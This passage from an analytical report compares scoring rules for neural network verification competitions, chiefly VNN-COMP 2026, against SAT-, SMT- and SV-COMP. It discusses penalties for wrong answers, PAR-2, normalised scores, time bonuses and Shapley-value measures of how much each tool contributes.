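nnenum received one of its 58 penalties on ACAS Xu, one on cersyve, and the other 56 on the remaining benchmarks it entered. Its developers do not explain them either. In 2026 they added some support for residual connections, which let a layer's input skip ahead to a later layer. The cersyve networks have such connections, so the new code may have caused the error there. It can't explain the one on ACAS Xu, whose networks are plain sequences of fully connected layers.

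### How severe the penalty should be

One reason for leniency is that neural network verifiers are young, and a severe penalty could discourage people from entering new ones. David Shriver, who has no institutional affiliation, describes Agate as an early implementation. The bug in its counterexample output largely caused its score of 0 on every benchmark. Its total of −6,050 on ACAS Xu is consistent with 100 correct proofs and 47 penalties, and the benchmark has 47 known violations. If the organisers had treated the invalid counterexamples as unsolved instances, Agate would have scored about 54 there.

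VNN-COMP's organisers could copy SV-COMP's rule that a tool loses no points for a correct "false" verdict with an unconfirmed witness, even though they rarely know the correct verdict beforehand. Whenever another tool supplies a valid counterexample, the organisers know that the property is violated, so they could give 0 points to a tool that reported the violation without a valid counterexample. Agate would still have received penalties for reporting violations of properties that seem to hold. The reasoning of Barbosa and colleagues also supports this change, because the organisers' checker detects a bad counterexample immediately.

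Rounding is another reason for leniency. Suppose the largest output of a network lies just below the threshold, so the property holds, but ONNX Runtime rounds the output up to the threshold. A point reported by another tool then passes as an exact counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property loses 150 points. The 2026 tolerance does not prevent this, because it covers only points that narrowly miss the output constraint.

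But rounding probably explains few of the 2026 penalties. Five tools received none, although most of them ran on nearly all the same benchmarks and rounding should have affected them too. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP look more like a systematic fault, especially since even SuperSimple found every known violation there.

The main argument for strict penalties is that users rely on proofs they cannot check. Winterer and colleagues think a single error makes a solver untrustworthy for the whole division. This applies even more to VNN-COMP, because for each false proof its organisers catch, there may be others they miss.

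The winner in 2026 would have been different under a stricter rule that set a tool's score on a benchmark to 0 if it received any penalty there. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, where it still had 59 × 10 − 150 = 440 points. Its overall score was 2,344.0, and its results on the other benchmarks imply that SoundnessBench contributed at least 82.5 of that. Without that contribution it would have had at most 2,261.5, less than the 2,278.6 of Vibecheck, which had no penalties.

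Whether that would have been fair depends on the kind of mistake. If α,β-CROWN reported a proof that another tool refuted, there is a good case for taking away its credit for every proof on that benchmark. If it found a real violation but wrote an invalid counterexample, losing first place would be too harsh. The organisers would have to distinguish these two mistakes before making the penalty stricter.

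They could then follow SMT-COMP's 2021 rule and let an error affect only answers of the same kind. A tool with a refuted proof would lose its points for proofs on the benchmark but keep its points for counterexamples. If NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP were false proofs, it would have kept its credit for 573 violations, which ONNX Runtime had confirmed individually, and scored 53 on the benchmark instead of 0.

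## Ranking tools by instances solved and time taken

When one verifier solves more instances and another is much faster on those it solves, the winner can depend on the competition's scoring rules. The SAT Competition combines the number solved and the time taken into a single score, SMT-COMP and SV-COMP use time mainly to break ties, and VNN-COMP has ignored time since 2023, apart from the time limits.

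### PAR-2

PAR-2 is an average over all N instances:

PAR-2 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here pᵢ is the time the tool took to solve instance i, or 2T if it did not solve it, where T is the time limit. A lower score is better. The SAT Competition has ranked solvers this way since 2017. Before that, it ranked them by the number of instances solved and used run time to break ties.

Solving one more instance lowers the sum by at least the time limit T and at most 2T. With 400 instances and a limit of 5,000 seconds, as in the 2025 Main track, one more solved instance lowers the average score by 12.5 to 25 seconds. A solver can make up for a missed instance if it is 12.5 to 25 seconds faster on average on the others.

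Suppose three verifiers try four instances with a limit of 100 seconds. All four properties hold, and nobody gives a wrong answer.

| Tool | Result | PAR-2 | SMT-COMP order | SV-COMP points | VNN-COMP points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves three, 90 s each | 117.5 | 3rd | 6 | 30 |
| B | Solves three, 1 s each | 50.75 | 2nd | 6 | 30 |
| C | Solves all four, 95 s each | 95 | 1st | 8 | 40 |

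B's PAR-2 score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 200)/4 = 50.75, so B wins clearly under the SAT Competition's rule, while C wins under the other three rules. VNN-COMP scores A and B equally, although B is 90 times faster.

B's victory depends on the time limit. If the organisers raise the limit to 200 seconds and A and B still miss the fourth instance, B's score rises to 100.75 while C's stays at 95, so C wins. C overtakes B when the limit exceeds 188.5 seconds. With a limit of 50 seconds, A and C solve nothing and B wins by a wide margin.

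The factor of 2 is a convention, but it affects the ranking. With a limit of 100 seconds, C overtakes B if an unsolved instance counts as more than 3.77 times the limit. Researchers who tune solver settings often use a factor of 10, which gives PAR-10 scores of 250.75 for B and 95 for C. The right factor depends on the user. An engineer who has to prove every property before a release needs C, while someone who checks thousands of easy properties every night may prefer B.

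PAR-2 also needs an adjustment for neural network verification, where time limits vary greatly between benchmarks. An unsolved safeNLP instance, with a 20-second limit, would add 40 seconds to the sum, but one with a 15-minute limit would add 1,800. The ranking would then depend mostly on the benchmarks with the longest limits. Dividing each time by its instance's time limit avoids this, because a solved instance then adds between 0 and 1 and an unsolved one adds 2.

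### SMT-COMP's ordered score

SMT-COMP ranks solvers by errors and then by correct answers. If two solvers tie on both, Winterer and colleagues compare their total wall time over the division, and then total CPU time. These totals exclude unsolved instances.

Ranking by instances solved, with ties broken by time, avoids an arbitrary factor, but it makes one extra solved instance worth more than any saving in time. The tie-break can also be unfair when two solvers solve equally many instances but not the same ones, because the solver that solved the harder ones probably took longer and so loses.

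SMT-COMP publishes several rankings from the same runs in its Single Query Track:

| Ranking | Which answers count |
|---|---|
| Parallel | All answers within 20 minutes of wall time |
| Sequential | Only answers that took at most 20 minutes of CPU time |
| 24 seconds | Only answers within 24 seconds of wall time |
| Sat, unsat | Only answers on satisfiable, or only on unsatisfiable, instances |

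If a solver keeps four cores busy for 10 minutes, its answer counts in the parallel ranking but not in the sequential one. The 24-second ranking suits people whose software sends a solver many short queries, such as developers of program verifiers.

VNN-COMP could compute a short-limit ranking from its existing runs without extra machine time, because it already records every run time.

SMT-COMP uses PAR-2 only for its 2026 rule that a derived solver must beat its base solver by 10% to win. How hard this is depends on the division. In the 2025 Equality division, cvc5 timed out on 2,712 instances. PAR-2 counts each as 2,400 seconds, for a total of 6.5 million seconds. To meet the 10% requirement, a solver derived from cvc5 and equally fast on the 1,714 instances cvc5 solved would have had to solve at least 272 more.

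In an easy division, a derived solver can reach the 10% threshold with a small speed-up, without solving any new instances. If the base solver solves 990 of 1,000 instances in 60 seconds each, its times add up to 83,400 seconds, including the ten timeouts. Cutting the average time on the solved instances from 60 to 51 seconds is then enough.

### Recognition across divisions

From 2014 to 2018, SMT-COMP added up each solver's scores over all the divisions it entered. The organisers replaced this total with two other awards in 2019 because it favoured solvers that entered many divisions. In 2025 they brought back an overall ranking alongside those awards, using the squared scores described in the previous section.

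The biggest lead award compares the first- and second-placed solvers in each division. If they solved n₁ and n₂ instances, the lead is (n₁ + 1)/(n₂ + 1), and the solver with the largest lead across all divisions wins. In the example with four instances, C's lead is 5/4 = 1.25.

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, this award would have gone to Vibecheck for SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN solved more instances there, 59 against 53, but its one penalty would have put it below every tool without errors. PyRAT would then have come second with 21 instances, giving Vibecheck a lead of 54/22 = 2.45. The next largest leads would have been 1.62 for ACT on ViT, where nobody has confirmed its 200 claimed proofs, and 1.61 for α,β-CROWN on the traffic sign benchmark. An award for one large lead is therefore risky when the organisers cannot check proofs.

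The largest contribution award goes to the solver that the others would miss most. It relies on the virtual best solver, explained below.

### SV-COMP's normalised scores and quantile plots

SV-COMP ranks verifiers by points and breaks ties by CPU time. It also combines related categories into larger ones. Because the related categories differ greatly in size, adding up their points would give the largest categories the most weight. The organisers instead divide a verifier's points in each category by its number of tasks, add up the results and multiply the sum by the average number of tasks per category.

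Suppose category X has 1,000 tasks and category Y has 100.

| Verifier | Points in X | Points in Y | Plain sum | Points per task, added up | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 40 | 1,540 | 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 1,045 |
| Q | 1,200 | 140 | 1,340 | 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 | 1,430 |

P has more points in total, but Q wins because it is much better in the small category. Multiplying by the average of 550 tasks at the end does not affect the order and only brings the scores back to a familiar scale.

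SV-COMP also draws score-based quantile plots. The organisers sort a verifier's correct answers from fastest to slowest and draw a curve through them, with accumulated points on the horizontal axis and the time of each answer on the vertical axis. Wrong answers shift the start of the curve to the left. For example, a verifier with 100 correct "true" verdicts and two false alarms starts at −32 and ends at 168, its total score. A low curve means fast answers, and a start far to the left means an unreliable tool.

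The VNN-COMP report by Ladner and colleagues contains cactus plots, which show how many instances each tool solves within a given time. Readers can use them to see which tool would solve the most instances under a shorter time limit, but the plots do not show penalties.

### VNN-COMP's normalised score

VNN-COMP gives equal weight to benchmarks rather than instances. A tool's score on a benchmark is

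100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points)

and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks, with negative totals counted as 0. The regular track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score would have been 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points and 3,164 solved instances, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 instances.

Weighting benchmarks equally prevents safeNLP, which has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, from dominating the ranking. It also makes each instance count for much more on small benchmarks. One more solved instance adds 0.09 points on safeNLP but 5.6 on VGGNet16, where the best tool solved all 18 instances.

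α,β-CROWN led Vibecheck by 65.4 points, of which 38.9 came from the traffic sign benchmark. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, and no tool proved a property. The 14 additional counterexamples would have been worth 1.3 points on safeNLP. Vibecheck recovered 17 points on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN was penalized. The top two tools ranked in the same order by score and by solved instances, but the size of the score gap is a poor measure of how much better one method is than the other.

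The score also rewards tools that support many kinds of network, as the places from fifth to eighth show.

| Tool | Final score | Instances solved | Benchmarks entered | Average score per benchmark entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 19 | 60.5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 13 | 81.2 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 11 | 91.0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 21 | 46.9 |

Bright did at least as well as NNV on every benchmark it entered, yet it finished two places lower because NNV earned 339 points on the 13 benchmarks that Bright skipped. This result is reasonable if the ranking is meant to identify a general-purpose verifier. The individual benchmark tables would be more useful to someone who needs to verify a type of network that both tools support.

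### Why an entrant can change the order of the others

Dividing by the best tool's points makes each score depend on which tools take part, so a tool can change the order of two others by entering or withdrawing. SV-COMP's method avoids this.

Suppose two benchmarks have 100 instances each, and no tool gives a wrong answer. Tool R is excellent on the first benchmark but cannot read the networks in the second.

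| Tool | Solved on benchmark 1 | Solved on benchmark 2 | Score if R takes part | Score if R withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 60 | 50 + 75 = 125 | 100 + 75 = 175 |
| Q | 30 | 80 | 30 + 100 = 130 | 60 + 100 = 160 |
| R | 100 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 | – |

If R, which finishes last, withdraws, the winner changes from Q to P, although P and Q solve exactly the same instances in both cases. This happens because each instance on the first benchmark, where P is stronger than Q, is worth half as much when R takes part.

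Removing any one tool from the 2026 results, with the other tools' points unchanged, does not change the order of the rest. The remaining tools' scores could change only if the removed tool were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck or ACT, because only these three had the sole highest score on any benchmark.

Organisers could avoid the problem by dividing by the number of instances, as SV-COMP does. α,β-CROWN would still have won in 2026, with about 2,216 points to Vibecheck's 2,161. But on a very hard benchmark where the best tool solves 5 of 100 instances, nobody could score more than 5 points, so the benchmark would hardly affect the ranking. Under VNN-COMP's current rule, such a benchmark counts fully, but a tool gets 100 points for solving a single instance if no other tool solves any. Organisers of a new comparison could publish both scores and examine any benchmark where the two differ greatly.

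### VNN-COMP's time bonus

In 2021 and 2022, VNN-COMP gave the fastest tool on each solved instance a bonus of 2 points and the second fastest 1 point. To stop tiny differences from deciding the bonus, the organisers counted runtimes below 1 second as 1 second and treated runtimes within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal.

A bonus of this size mattered mostly between tools that solved nearly the same instances. If only two tools competed, the faster one gained 1 point on the other for each instance that both solved, while an instance that only one solved earned that tool 12 points. A tool therefore had to be faster on 13 shared instances to outweigh one that only its rival solved.

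The competition has given no bonus since 2023. The rules for 2024, 2025 and 2026 give every tool with a correct answer within the limit the same points, but do not explain why. One possible reason is that short times are difficult to measure. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that some tools' start-up time depended on whether they used the graphics card. The overhead correction, which subtracts only the shortest start-up time, therefore put runs on the graphics card at a disadvantage. The organisers also published results with a separate correction for each mode.

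The 2026 run times show how much a bonus would still depend on this correction. On the first nine ACAS Xu instances, ACT took 1.0 to 2.2 seconds after the correction, and α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds. If ACT's start-up time had been overestimated by one second, fixing that error would have moved ACT from ahead of α,β-CROWN to behind it on six of the nine instances.

Without a bonus, however, developers gain no points by making a verifier faster on instances it already solves. A verifier that takes 100 seconds per instance scores the same as one that takes 2, although the difference matters to a user with thousands of properties to check. Organisers could restore some incentive for speed without measuring fractions of a second, for example by adding a separate ranking that uses a tenth of each time limit.

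The 2021 rules also distinguished easy violations from hard ones. A counterexample earned only 1 point if random tests or a simple attack could find one, and 10 points otherwise. Müller and colleagues report that by 2022 every counterexample earned 10 points again. This change can greatly affect scores on benchmarks with many easy violations. On the CORA benchmark in 2026, NNV found 104 violations, proved nothing and scored 68.4. If the 126 violations that the minimal tool SuperSimple found there counted as easy, NNV's score would drop to about 27. The 2021 rule more directly measured the ability to prove properties, but its results depended on the attack that the organisers chose.

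Organisers have also computed alternative rankings to see how much a rule matters. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes a ranking that penalises counterexamples with missing or wrong output values. Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative scoring scheme for 2025 under which NNV and nnenum, fifth and sixth in the official ranking, swap places.

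### What a tool adds to the others

A ranking helps a user choose a single tool, but a user who can run several needs to know which ones complement each other. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical tool that matches the best real tool on each instance. In the example with tools A, B and C, it solves three instances in 1 second each, like B, and the fourth in 95 seconds, like C. Its PAR-2 score is 24.5, about half of B's.

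A tool's marginal contribution is the amount by which the virtual best solver gets worse without it.

| Tool removed | Instances the others solve together | PAR-2 of the others together | Loss in instances | Loss in PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 24.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 91.25 | 0 | 66.75 |
| C | 3 | 50.75 | 1 | 26.25 |

C contributes most if only solved instances count, and B contributes most if time counts as well. A contributes nothing in either case, because another tool is faster on every instance A solves.

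SMT-COMP's largest contribution award uses the same idea. For each division, Winterer and colleagues calculate the share of instances solved by the virtual best solver that would be lost without a given solver. This share is 25% for solver C. They then give more weight to divisions with more solvers and instances. The award excludes solvers with errors, as well as divisions with only one or two sound solvers.

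Marginal contribution undervalues tools that resemble each other. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80 instances of the lsnc-relu benchmark, and no other tool solved more than nine. Removing either of the two leaves the virtual best solver unchanged, because the other still solves everything, so each has a marginal contribution of 0. The same can happen to a base solver when somebody enters a derived version of it.

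The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, solves this problem. When tools are added to a portfolio one at a time, each receives credit for the instances that no earlier tool could solve. A tool's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

If only solved instances count, Shapley values can be computed more simply. When k tools solve an instance, each is equally likely to join before the others, so each receives 1/k of the credit. In the example, A, B and C each get a third of the credit for each of the first three instances, and C gets all the credit for the fourth. Their Shapley values are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to the four instances the team solves.

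On lsnc-relu, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties. Both proved all 68, so each gets 34 points. They share credit for the 12 violations with NNV, which found nine, and PyRAT, which found eight. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck have Shapley values of about 37.7 each, while NNV and PyRAT have between 2 and 2.6.

All these measures assume that the answers are correct. A false proof on an instance that no other tool can solve looks like a valuable contribution. On ViT, ACT reported up to 77 proofs that no other tool found, and its contribution there would be large only if those proofs are correct.

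### Whether verifiers complement each other

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) applied these measures in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran several verifiers on 79 networks and checked whether small changes to an input could alter the classification. They ran the tools as a user would, whereas VNN-COMP lets developers tune them for each benchmark. No verifier was best on all instances, and the tools solved partly different ones. König and colleagues measured these differences with the Shapley value, among other methods. They concluded that a portfolio, which runs several verifiers or picks one for each instance, could do better than any single tool.

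The VNN-COMP 2026 results suggest that combining tools in a portfolio would help less, at least when developers tune their own tools. α,β-CROWN had the best score, outright or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Other tools found more proofs or more violations than α,β-CROWN on only three benchmarks. ACT claimed 77 more proofs on ViT, Vibecheck found one more violation on TinyImageNet, and SobolBox received credit for one more unsat answer on cGAN.

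Totals do not show whether tools solve the same instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved 38 and 33 of the 60 instances in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. If Vibecheck's 33 are all among α,β-CROWN's 38, running both tools solves no more instances than running α,β-CROWN alone. If they overlap as little as possible, the two tools together solve all 60. The organisers publish per-instance result files, which show the actual overlap and are enough to calculate the virtual best solver and every tool's Shapley value for the whole competition.
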